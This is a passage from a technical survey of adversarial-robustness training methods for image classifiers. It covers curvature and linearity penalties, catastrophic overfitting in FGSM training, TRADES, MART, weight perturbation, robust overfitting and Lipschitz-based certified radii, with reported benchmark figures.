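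Two networks trained only on clean images, a wide residual network and a ResNet-18, had 0% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE, the wide residual network reached 41.4% robust accuracy and 83.1% clean accuracy, compared with 45.8% and 87.3% for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. The ResNet-18 reached 36.3% robust accuracy, compared with 43.7% with adversarial training. Low curvature therefore clearly produces robustness, though less than adversarial training does.

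Gradient masking does not seem to explain the gain. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that used no gradients was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. Qin and colleagues later tested a published CURE network with a stronger attack that targeted each wrong class in turn, and measured 37.57% accuracy. Their own version, trained with a smooth activation function and a better learning-rate schedule, reached 45.43%, while adversarial training under the same conditions reached 48.79%.

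The saving in computation is harder to estimate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count 2 backward passes for the penalty and around 10 for a strong attack, but they leave out the computation needed to differentiate the penalty with respect to the weights. If a penalty on one gradient takes 5 passes, a penalty on the difference between two gradients should take about 10, compared with 16 for PGD-7. Much of the remaining saving comes from the short fine-tuning run, but adversarial training can also start from a pretrained network.

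### Penalising the worst linear error

Local linearity regularisation (LLR) grew out of an experiment with weak attacks. Qin and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and robust accuracy under their strongest attack was 0%. With four or more, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. Models trained against a weak attack had developed a loss so jagged that the attack could not maximise it.

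The definition of γ immediately gives a bound on the damage from any allowed perturbation:

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ · ∇L(x) | + γ(ε, x)

LLR penalises both terms on the right. Training minimises

L(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · | δ* · ∇L(x) |

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear estimate is furthest off, and λ and μ are separate strengths. The software finds δ* by starting from a random perturbation and taking a few gradient steps to widen the gap. LLR therefore still runs a search at every update, but a weaker search is enough. With two steps and μ set to zero, robust accuracy was 44.50%, where PGD-2 training had given 0%. A model in adversarial training can lower its loss by bending it so that a short search goes astray. LLR penalises that bending.

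A steep but perfectly linear loss would incur no penalty from γ alone, or from CURE. Cross-entropy makes such a loss unlikely. Suppose a logistic model gives the true label a probability p, and a perturbation lowers the model's score by a. To first order the loss rises by (1 − p)a, and the curvature adds ½p(1 − p)a². The square of the first-order rise is at most 2/p times the curvature term, so unless p is tiny, a loss with little curvature must also have little slope. Qin and colleagues prove the same bound for many classes, up to the error of a quadratic approximation. They still found that the slope term helped on ImageNet.

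Training a ResNet-152 for 110 epochs on 128 of Google's TPU cores took 7 hours using LLR with two search steps, and 36 hours using adversarial training with 30 PGD steps. LLR also gave better results at 4/255, with 47.0% robust and 72.7% clean accuracy, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training. These figures cover 1,000 test images. At 16/255, LLR needed ten steps, robust accuracy was about 6% for both methods, and LLR's clean accuracy was lower, at 51.2% compared with 64.1%.

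LLR's fivefold speed-up depends heavily on the comparison with 30-step PGD. By a rough count, which agrees well with the measured times, two-step LLR takes 11 passes per update and PGD-30 takes 62. But PGD-4 takes only 10. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with different numbers of steps, four steps gave 45.91% robust accuracy and 16 gave 46.14%, so an efficient adversarial baseline would have needed about as much computation as LLR. Qin and colleagues believed that ImageNet needed many more steps, but the later success of PGD-3 on Swin-B suggests that it does not when the training recipe is good and the network is pretrained.

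On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, LLR's best network had 52.81% robust accuracy, three points more than adversarial training on the same architecture. The published network for TRADES, a method that combines adversarial examples with a penalty, scored about the same under the same attack, at 52.58%. Both LLR and CURE predate AutoAttack, but the attack that Qin and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 resembles AutoAttack's targeted component, so those figures are probably close to the truth. They judged that attack too slow for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and used a weaker one there.

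### How FGSM training collapses

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step adversarial training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports it in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a developer who tested the model only with FGSM would have concluded that its robustness had doubled.

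Several groups have since examined the event in detail, and their measurements fit together into a sequence:

1. Early in training the loss is nearly linear, and FGSM finds almost the worst perturbation. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM.
2. For some images, the loss begins to rise and fall again within the budget. The full FGSM step passes over the peak and can land where the loss is lower than at the clean image. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, calls such points abnormal adversarial examples.
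3. Training on these points lowers the loss where the step lands and leaves the peak alone. The decision boundary becomes more distorted, and more images produce abnormal examples.
4. The input gradient stops pointing towards harmful perturbations. FGSM no longer fools the model, so the model is in effect training on clean images.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, showed the peaks by attacking a collapsed model, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of many sizes. The model's accuracy was surprisingly high after a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply after a step of just 2/255. They call this pattern epsilon overfitting, because the model resists only some sizes of perturbation.

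The collapse is faster than it appears in a log kept once per epoch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved an FGSM-trained model every 25 batches and found that the steep part of the fall in robust accuracy lasted about 75 batches. In one run, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A weak multi-step attack can miss the collapse. Under PGD with three steps of 2/255, accuracy after the collapse was 86%.

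The alignment of the input gradient gives some warning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure it as the average of

cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

where η is uniform random noise within the budget. The value is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. Teymourian and colleagues propose a cheaper version, PertAlign, which compares the gradient used to build the perturbation with the gradient at the perturbed image. Single-step training already computes the first, and the weight update yields the second if the software carries backpropagation one layer further, to the input. In their run both measures began to fall at batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD separated visibly at about batch 3,825. The share of abnormal examples reacted later than either measure. Pan saw a longer warning period, with a related cosine falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches.

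Collapse can also occur in shallow networks and with multi-step attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, and the PGD-2 model of Qin and colleagues, trained with a two-step attack, had also ended at 0%. Starting FGSM from a random point, a popular remedy, only allows larger budgets before collapse occurs. On CIFAR-10 it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%.

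### Penalties that keep the loss linear

GradAlign, the remedy of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds one minus the gradient alignment to the FGSM training loss:

λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ]

CURE penalises any change in the gradient, in length or direction. GradAlign penalises only changes in direction, because it is meant to keep the FGSM step accurate, and training on the adversarial examples provides the robustness. With this penalty, FGSM training avoided collapse at perturbation budgets where a random start did not prevent it, and came close to the robustness of PGD-10 training.

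Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, offer a way to see what CURE and GradAlign have in common. For an ℓ2 budget, they find the worst perturbation by repeating one operation: compute the gradient at the current perturbed point, scale it to length ε and use it as the next perturbation. The process converges if

K = 2ε‖H‖ / ‖∇L(x)‖₂

is below 1. CURE reduces the curvature in the numerator. GradAlign makes the first gradient nearly the right answer, so that little is left for later steps to correct. The ratio also shows how a gradient penalty could make matters worse for single-step training, since shrinking the gradient without shrinking the curvature raises K.

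GradAlign slows training because it requires double backpropagation through at least one extra gradient, which by the earlier count adds about 5 passes to FGSM's 4. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, aligned the model's scores at the two points instead of its gradients. This took half GradAlign's training time and gave better results. They then dropped the alignment term, kept only the noise on the images, and still avoided the collapse.

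Other penalties also avoid computing a second gradient. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the linear approximation error, much as LLR does, and also scales the FGSM step. In 2024, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues introduced ELLE, an efficient regulariser that encourages the loss surface to be locally linear. Lin instead penalises abnormal adversarial examples as they appear. At a budget of 16/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed in the ninth epoch, and suppressing the abnormal examples prevented the collapse.

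Some of these methods have done less well in later comparisons. Pan gives AutoAttack results from a benchmark that trained every method with the same protocol at 8/255. Each entry is the mean robust accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across repeated runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
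| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |
| Penalty on abnormal examples | 47.38 ± 0.18 | 22.74 ± 1.17 | 8.74 ± 11.65 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero here because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10, usually one saved before the collapse. Standard deviations of 25 and 12 points mean some runs stayed robust and others failed. GradAlign, the oldest of the three penalties, is the only one with consistent results on all three datasets, and it trails PGD training by about two points.

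The ranking changes on less familiar data. Teymourian and colleagues gave each method its best published settings and kept them fixed across datasets. On PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images, the model trained with the penalty on abnormal examples had 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack. ELLE remained robust but needed substantially more time or memory. They also searched for better settings, since poor ones could explain a failure on PathMNIST. For several of the older methods, they found none that worked, or only settings that badly hurt results on other datasets.

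### What causes the collapse

Wong, Rice and Kolter, who named catastrophic overfitting in 2020, suggested that a random start helps because it varies the perturbations. Plain FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget, so it trains the model only at the corners of the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ruled out this explanation by changing PGD-10 training to push each finished perturbation to the nearest corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10, so training only at the corners is harmless if the attack picks the right corner.

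They proposed that a random start helps by making perturbations shorter on average, which makes the linear estimate more accurate. At 8/255, the usual random start gives perturbations about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. So they trained with a 7/255 step and no random start, stopping early in case of collapse. Robust accuracy was 45.35%, nearly the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The full step of 8/255 gave 36.35%.

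Length may also account for some of the evidence behind a rival explanation. Mehouachi and Jabari noticed that training collapsed under an ℓ∞ budget but not under an ℓ2 budget. They blame gradients concentrated on a few pixel values, which they measure by

PR₁ = ( ‖∇L‖₁ / ‖∇L‖₂ )²

PR₁ equals the number of pixel values when the gradient is spread evenly across them, and 1 when a single pixel value holds all of it. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, so when PR₁ is low, its step points in a very different direction from the gradient. The proposed remedy adjusts the norm during training, moving closer to ℓ2 when the gradient is concentrated. But the ℓ2 budget was only 32/255, or 0.125, while a full ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Intermediate norms also shorten the perturbation when ε stays the same. A fair test would hold the Euclidean length constant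 and vary only the norm.

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to large steps of fixed size, which let the model fit the few places where those steps land. The corner experiment counts against part of this, because its perturbations also had a fixed size in every pixel value and training stayed stable. The results of their own method, SORA, point towards overshooting instead. SORA sets the maximum step from a running average v of

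( sign(g) · g′ ) / ‖g‖₁

where g is the gradient used for the attack and g′ the gradient at the perturbed image. If the loss is linear, the two match and the ratio is 1. The maximum step is 0.02/(1 − v), or twice the budget if that is smaller. At a budget of 8/255 it starts to shrink when v falls below about 0.68, and at v = 0 it is about 5/255. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount up to this maximum. The calculation uses gradients from the previous batch, so it adds no passes.

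On PathMNIST, SORA had 35.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise to FGSM. Removing SORA's random sampling of step sizes barely changed its accuracy under PGD-10, from 45.56% to 45.35%, but removing the adaptive maximum reduced it to 17.23%. Shortening the step when the loss bends therefore mattered far more on this dataset than varying the step at random. The CIFAR-10 results cannot test this idea, because SORA used the maximum step there almost throughout.

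Abnormal adversarial examples look more like a stage of the collapse than its cause. They became more common only after the gradient alignment began to fall, and the penalty on them failed on PathMNIST. They may still speed up the collapse, which would explain why suppressing them works on easier datasets.

Loss of local linearity is the best-supported explanation of the collapse so far. It precedes the fall in accuracy, and penalising it or shortening the step usually prevents the fall. In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar (2021) reports from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. An explanation based on the loss surface also doesn't account for why the weights move towards a jagged region of it, or why training never brings them back.

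Lin examines the layers of the network and argues that it forms "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which resist the training attack without any real robustness. Disrupting them with small changes to the weights prevented the collapse. If the shortcuts were confined to a few layers, restoring those layers should repair a collapsed model. Pan tried something similar, restoring the parts of the network that had changed most, but accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The damage therefore appears to be widespread.

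Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that barely affects the training loss. During the collapse, a running average of past weights stayed robust, at 44% to 46% under PGD-10. Pan evaluated the model along a straight line from that average to the current weights, recomputing the FGSM attack along the way. After the collapse, the training loss along this path varied by no more than 7.5%, yet the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. With so little difference in the loss, gradient descent does almost nothing to move the weights back.

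This experiment does not separate weight drift from the loss of linearity. The training loss is measured under FGSM, which does little damage once the input gradient no longer gives the direction of an effective attack, so the path should be flat in either case. The two accounts describe the same event, one in weight space and the other in input space. But the drift account explains why the model fails to recover, and it suggests returning to the averaged weights when validation accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 8 points.

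The reset also worked in a method that already penalised differences between the scores for clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset. None collapsed with it, and their mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. One run that reset at a fixed epoch, with no monitoring, reached 49.99%, which indicates that the benefit comes from returning to the average. Timing is critical, though. Raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the first reset by one epoch, and that run ended at 7.94%.

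On plain FGSM training, where Pan had measured the drift, the reset brought robust accuracy only to 38.34%, about what the benchmark had reported for FGSM without it. Pan attributes this to the drift having a consistent direction there, which eventually shifts the average too. Resetting the weights therefore seems to depend on penalties that keep the average robust. Four runs are also too few to rule out occasional failures. Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

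## Penalties added to adversarial training

Gradient and curvature penalties are meant to avoid the need for a strong attack during training. Other methods keep the attack and add a penalty to the loss to get more robustness from the same perturbed images.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced the best known of these methods, TRADES. It starts from an identity. A model fails on an attacked input either because it already misclassifies the clean version, or because it classifies the clean version correctly but the decision boundary lies within the perturbation budget. So

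robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Zhang and colleagues tested both models on CIFAR-10 with the PGD-20 attack. The model of Mądry and colleagues had an ordinary error, measured on clean images, of 12.7% and a boundary error, the additional error caused by the attack, of 40.3%. The TRADES model had a higher ordinary error, 15.1%, but a lower boundary error, 28.3%.

Both errors count mistakes, and a count gives gradient descent nothing to follow. TRADES replaces the ordinary error with the cross-entropy loss on the clean image, and the boundary error with a measure of how far the attacker can move the model's predicted probabilities p:

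L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

β is the regularisation strength, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = the sum over classes k of pₖ · log(pₖ/qₖ)

Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on a clean image and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on a perturbed version. The KL divergence between these predictions is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.2085. The third class adds nothing because its probability is unchanged. If the first class is correct, the clean loss is −log 0.7 = 0.357, and with β = 6 the TRADES loss is 0.357 + 6 × 0.2085 = 1.608. Adversarial training would use only the perturbed image and its true label, for a loss of −log 0.4 = 0.916.

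TRADES uses the true label only in the clean term of its loss. The penalty trains the model to match its own clean prediction on the perturbed image, whether or not that prediction is right, so developers can also apply it to images without labels. The attack has to maximise the divergence between the two predictions instead. Because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, PGD would not move if it started there. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise before the first step.

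A model that gives the same probabilities for every image has zero divergence, so a very large penalty weight β favours consistency over correctness. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 91.3% with β = 0.1, 87.0% with β = 1 and 81.7% with β = 5. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 26.5%, 44.7% and 50.6% respectively. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 therefore added 18 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.

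The theory behind the penalty covers classification into two classes. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the robust error, with one term for ordinary error and one for the boundary, and show that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. They describe the extension to more classes as a heuristic.

### MART

If a model misclassifies a clean image, the TRADES penalty pushes its prediction on the perturbed version towards the same mistake. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, studied how such images affect adversarial training. They trained a small network with PGD-10 and selected the 13% of training images that it still misclassified, along with an equal number that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network, leaving one of the two groups unperturbed. Robustness dropped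 sharply when they left the misclassified images unperturbed, but only slightly when they did the same with the correctly classified ones. A divergence penalty also helped more on the misclassified images.

Their method, MART, minimises

BCE( p(x′), y ) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x))

where x′ is the perturbed image and p_y(x) the probability of the true class on the clean one. In the example above, the last factor is 0.3. If the second class were the right one, so that the model misclassified the clean image, it would be 0.8. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, adds −log(1 − m) to the usual loss on the perturbed image, where m is the highest probability of any wrong class. MART therefore restores the true label to the perturbed image, which TRADES had removed, and applies the consistency penalty mostly where the model is wrong or unsure.

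Wang and colleagues reported 55.57% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 under PGD-20, against 50.25% for TRADES. AutoAttack gives a different ranking. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) compares the methods on a wide residual network, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.07% | 56.10% | 52.60% |
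| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.33% | 53.08% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 51.10% |

MART is the most robust method under PGD-20 but the least robust under AutoAttack, where it falls below adversarial training with no penalty. Its developers had checked for gradient masking with a gradient-free attack, which was no stronger than PGD, but this check did not reveal the weakness that AutoAttack found. Under AutoAttack, TRADES is still more robust than adversarial training with no penalty, but only by half a point, and its clean accuracy is 1.4 points lower. Some later reports find that individual TRADES runs are also less robust than they appear.

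### RegMix

Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, apply divergence penalties to fast adversarial training, which uses a very short attack. Their baseline, FGSM-PGK, starts each perturbation from information saved in earlier epochs. It then penalises the squared difference between the model's outputs at the starting perturbation and at the finished one. A squared difference treats the two outputs alike. The divergence does not: in the three-class example it is 0.208 in one direction and 0.234 in the other. RegMix uses both directions, with different weights, and adds a third term for the clean image:

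a · KL(p_end ‖ p_start) + b · KL(p_start ‖ p_end) + c · KL(p_end ‖ p_clean)

The weights a, b and c were 50, 20 and 20 for CIFAR-10 but 1,200, 700 and 700 for CIFAR-100, so a developer using a new dataset will probably need to search for suitable weights.

For a ResNet-18 at 8/255, RegMix raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack only slightly, from 49.51% to 49.86% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.86% to 27.42% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy fell by 1.5 and 2.7 points. The CIFAR-10 gain under PGD-10 was 1.38 points, about four times the gain under AutoAttack. For a wide network at 16/255, RegMix scored 34.59% under AutoAttack, below the baseline's 34.81%, although Liu and Ojha claim that it also defends better against stronger attacks. Without a measure of spread across repeated runs, differences this small are weak evidence of any improvement.

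RegMix has a clearer advantage late in training. At 8/255, the wide network trained with FGSM-PGK reached 52.36% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint but only 40.25% at the last one. With RegMix, both figures were 53.04%.

### Robust overfitting

Models often lose robustness late in training, even when the training attack is strong. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked accuracy on test images. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8%, just after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. By epoch 200 it had fallen to 48.6%, although the robust loss on the training images kept decreasing. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. It also occurred with TRADES, where robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. On ImageNet at 4/255, continued training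 of a published model reduced its robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

In robust overfitting, unlike catastrophic overfitting, the training attack still works. The model resists it well on training images, but this resistance carries over less and less to new images. A ResNet-18 in the weight-perturbation experiments ended with 84% robust accuracy on its training images and 43% on test images, a gap of 41 points, compared with less than 10 in ordinary training.

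The simplest remedy is to keep the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues did so for plain PGD training, with the same architecture and attack as in the TRADES experiments, and measured 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES. They chose the checkpoint using the test images, which inflates the result a little, but in a separate experiment they used 1,000 held-out training images instead and found a checkpoint almost as good as the best.

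Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the progress that newer methods had made over PGD training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* suggests that early stopping is only part of the explanation. The TRADES code already stopped one epoch after the learning rate dropped, while the older PGD baseline had no early stopping. But even without early stopping, the PGD training of Rice and colleagues was much more robust than that of Mądry and colleagues. The TRADES and PGD experiments also differed in weight decay (0.0002 and 0.0005), attack initialisation and their use of batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network. Such settings can change robust accuracy by as much as a new penalty does, so small gains over a published baseline are weak evidence for a penalty unless the same group retrained the baseline.

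Standard remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping. A ResNet-18 trained to the end reached 44.8% robust accuracy with the best L2 weight decay and 47.0% with the best L1 penalty, while early stopping gave 53.1%. Weaker penalties did not prevent overfitting, and stronger ones kept the network from fitting its training data. Only extra data clearly helped. Early stopping with 500,000 additional images labelled by another model gave 59.8%.

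### Regularising the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) applies the idea of a worst case to the weights. Let ρ(w) be the average loss on adversarial examples for a network with weights w. AWP minimises

ρ(w) + [ max over v of ρ(w + v) − ρ(w) ]

The bracketed term is the penalty, which measures how much the loss can rise when the weights move slightly. The change v in each layer is limited to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights, typically 0.5%. The limit is relative because absolute sizes mean little in a ReLU network, where multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the output unchanged.

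Each update takes four steps:

1. PGD finds adversarial examples for the batch.
2. One gradient step moves the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on those examples.
3. The software computes the ordinary weight gradient at the shifted weights.
4. It applies that gradient and removes the shift.

Networks whose loss rises less when the weights change tend to have a smaller gap between training and test robustness, but a small gap does not ensure high test robustness. In the experiments in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, early stopping gave the smallest gap of all the methods but not the best test result, because it ended training when robust accuracy on the training images was only 60%. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) allows training to continue. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.4% to 54.7% at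 the last epoch and from 52.8% to 55.4% at the best epoch. Random changes to the weights did not help, because small ones barely affected the loss and large ones made the network hard to train.

On the wide network, AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% for adversarial training, from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES and from 51.10% to 54.23% for MART. These gains are several times larger than the difference between TRADES and plain adversarial training. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes them mainly to reduced robust overfitting. Larger weight perturbations reduced robustness, presumably because resisting them used up some of the network's capacity.

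Adaptive weight decay makes a smaller change. Ordinary weight decay uses a fixed λ, so its pull on the weights can be too weak at one stage of training and too strong at another. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, reset it at every update to

λ = c · ‖g‖ / ‖w‖

where g is the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights w. The decay term then always has c times the length of the loss gradient. With the CIFAR-10 setting of c = 0.022, that is 2.2%.

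For a wide network trained with PGD-7, replacing fixed weight decay with adaptive weight decay raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.19% to 50.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.53% to 27.15% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.31% to 87.08% and from 60.15% to 61.39%. The comparison is fair, because Ghiasi and colleagues searched carefully for the best fixed λ and used early stopping in both cases. But 45.19% is low, more than seven points below the plain adversarial training in the table above, which used a somewhat deeper network. One reason may be the smoothly falling learning rate, since Rice and colleagues found that every smooth schedule they tried reached lower peak robustness than a sudden drop. Adaptive weight decay may therefore partly make up for a poor schedule, and would probably add less to a stronger baseline.

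### What the penalties add to training time

Training with any of these penalties still runs the attack, which accounts for most of the computation. With ten attack steps, adversarial training takes 22 passes per update, 11 times as many as ordinary training. TRADES takes about 25, because it also needs the clean probabilities before the attack and trains on both versions of each image. MART takes about 24. AWP adds one forward and one backward pass to find the weight perturbation, for a total of 24, or 9% more than adversarial training alone. The measured increase in training time was about 8%. Adaptive weight decay needs only the lengths of two vectors that the update has already computed, so it adds negligible computation.

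AWP's overhead is a small share of training time only when the attack takes many steps. Added to PGD-3 training, the same two passes would increase the total from 8 to 10, or by 25%. RegMix saves time on the attack, but it backpropagates through three versions of each image, so the weight update takes about 6 passes instead of 2. AWP and adaptive weight decay are worth the extra compute for a developer who can already run adversarial training, but none of these methods makes it feasible for one who can't.

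### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

TRADES takes its name from a trade-off between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack, which its developers considered fundamental. They illustrate it with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose labels alternate in stripes of width ε. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker who can move inputs that far can always fool it. A classifier that labels every input positive is right half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier does better under attack.

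The stripes are artificial because the perturbation moves an input to a place where the other label is correct. A second argument, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as an informal theorem, avoids this problem. For some distributions, a classifier can be very accurate by combining many features that are each only weakly related to the label, but a robust classifier has to ignore them. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and each of 10,000 features equals 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. Shifting each feature by 0.06, a small fraction of the noise, makes one class look exactly like the other, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. If there is also one coarse feature that matches the label 90% of the time and is too large for the attacker to change, a classifier that uses it alone is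 90% accurate with or without the attack. Robustness then lowers clean accuracy by about ten points, however good the training method.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness is well established for linear models. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Javanmard and colleagues with describing the trade-off precisely and setting limits that apply to any algorithm. The same conflict may not hold for photographs. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that images of different classes in the standard datasets are well separated, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images can exist, although training may not find it. Raghunathan and colleagues argued in the same year that unlimited data could remove the trade-off.

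Nakkiran argued instead that robust training conflicts with simplicity, and that accuracy falls because the available classifiers are not complex enough. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) takes up this account and builds on a proof that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty called a nonlocal total variation, which depends on how much the classification changes within the perturbation budget around each input. Adversarial training is therefore regularised in a sense even without an added term, and the penalty discourages an intricate decision boundary that accuracy might require.

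The experiments support both replies to some extent. In the weight-perturbation comparison, a method that used extra unlabelled images reached 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% under AutoAttack, both higher than plain adversarial training achieved with a larger network. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust. Adaptive weight decay improved both clean and robust accuracy without new data or a larger network, so the baseline had not reached the point where raising one requires lowering the other. Varying β in TRADES produces a trade-off curve for one training method, and a better method can shift the whole curve.

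So far, no method has closed the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the ten most robust models in each benchmark category with ordinary models and finds that their clean accuracy is 4.6 to 15.1 points below that of the median ordinary model. The gap has narrowed over the years, but against the best ordinary models it is still at least 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet. Some of this gap comes from the size and training data of the best ordinary models, which few groups could match while running an attack at every update. But adversarial training also lowered the Swin Transformer's clean accuracy by seven points with the same network and pretraining.

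## Limits on the Lipschitz constant

Attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Knowing a network's Lipschitz constant also gives a lower limit, because for many inputs one forward pass is then enough to prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the prediction.

### Global and local constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

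for every pair of inputs. If the input moves a distance d, the output moves at most L·d. For a classifier, F is the vector of class scores. The predicted class itself jumps at a decision boundary and so has no finite constant. A local Lipschitz constant satisfies the same inequality only within a region, such as all points within ε of one image.

The gradient gives the slope at a single point. For a smooth function with one output, the local constant is the largest gradient norm in the region, and the global constant is the largest anywhere. These three values can differ widely. In the discussion of curvature, Model B has a loss of 0.2 + 0.1t + 5t² at distance t from the input. Its slope is 0.1 at the input and rises to 4.1 at a distance of 0.4, so the local constant within that distance is 4.1. The slope keeps growing beyond that, so there is no finite global constant.

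The slope at the input gave an estimated distance of 4.93 to the nearest adversarial example, but the actual distance was 0.304. The model errs once the loss rises by 0.493, and with a local Lipschitz constant of 4.1, that takes a distance of at least 0.493/4.1 = 0.120. This bound is shorter than the actual distance, but no adversarial example can be closer. A gradient or Jacobian penalty gives no such guarantee, because it limits the slope only at the training images.

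### From a score gap to a certificate

Suppose the top score leads the runner-up by a gap M. A perturbation δ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖₂. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by the same amount a. The gap then shrinks by 2a, while the vector moves only √2·a. So a move of length r closes the gap by at most √2·r, and the prediction cannot change as long as

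‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 · L)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this relationship to compute guarantees for large networks and to train networks with larger guarantees. Most tests of such networks use an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. If L is 1, certifying a prediction at that budget requires a gap of more than about 0.2.

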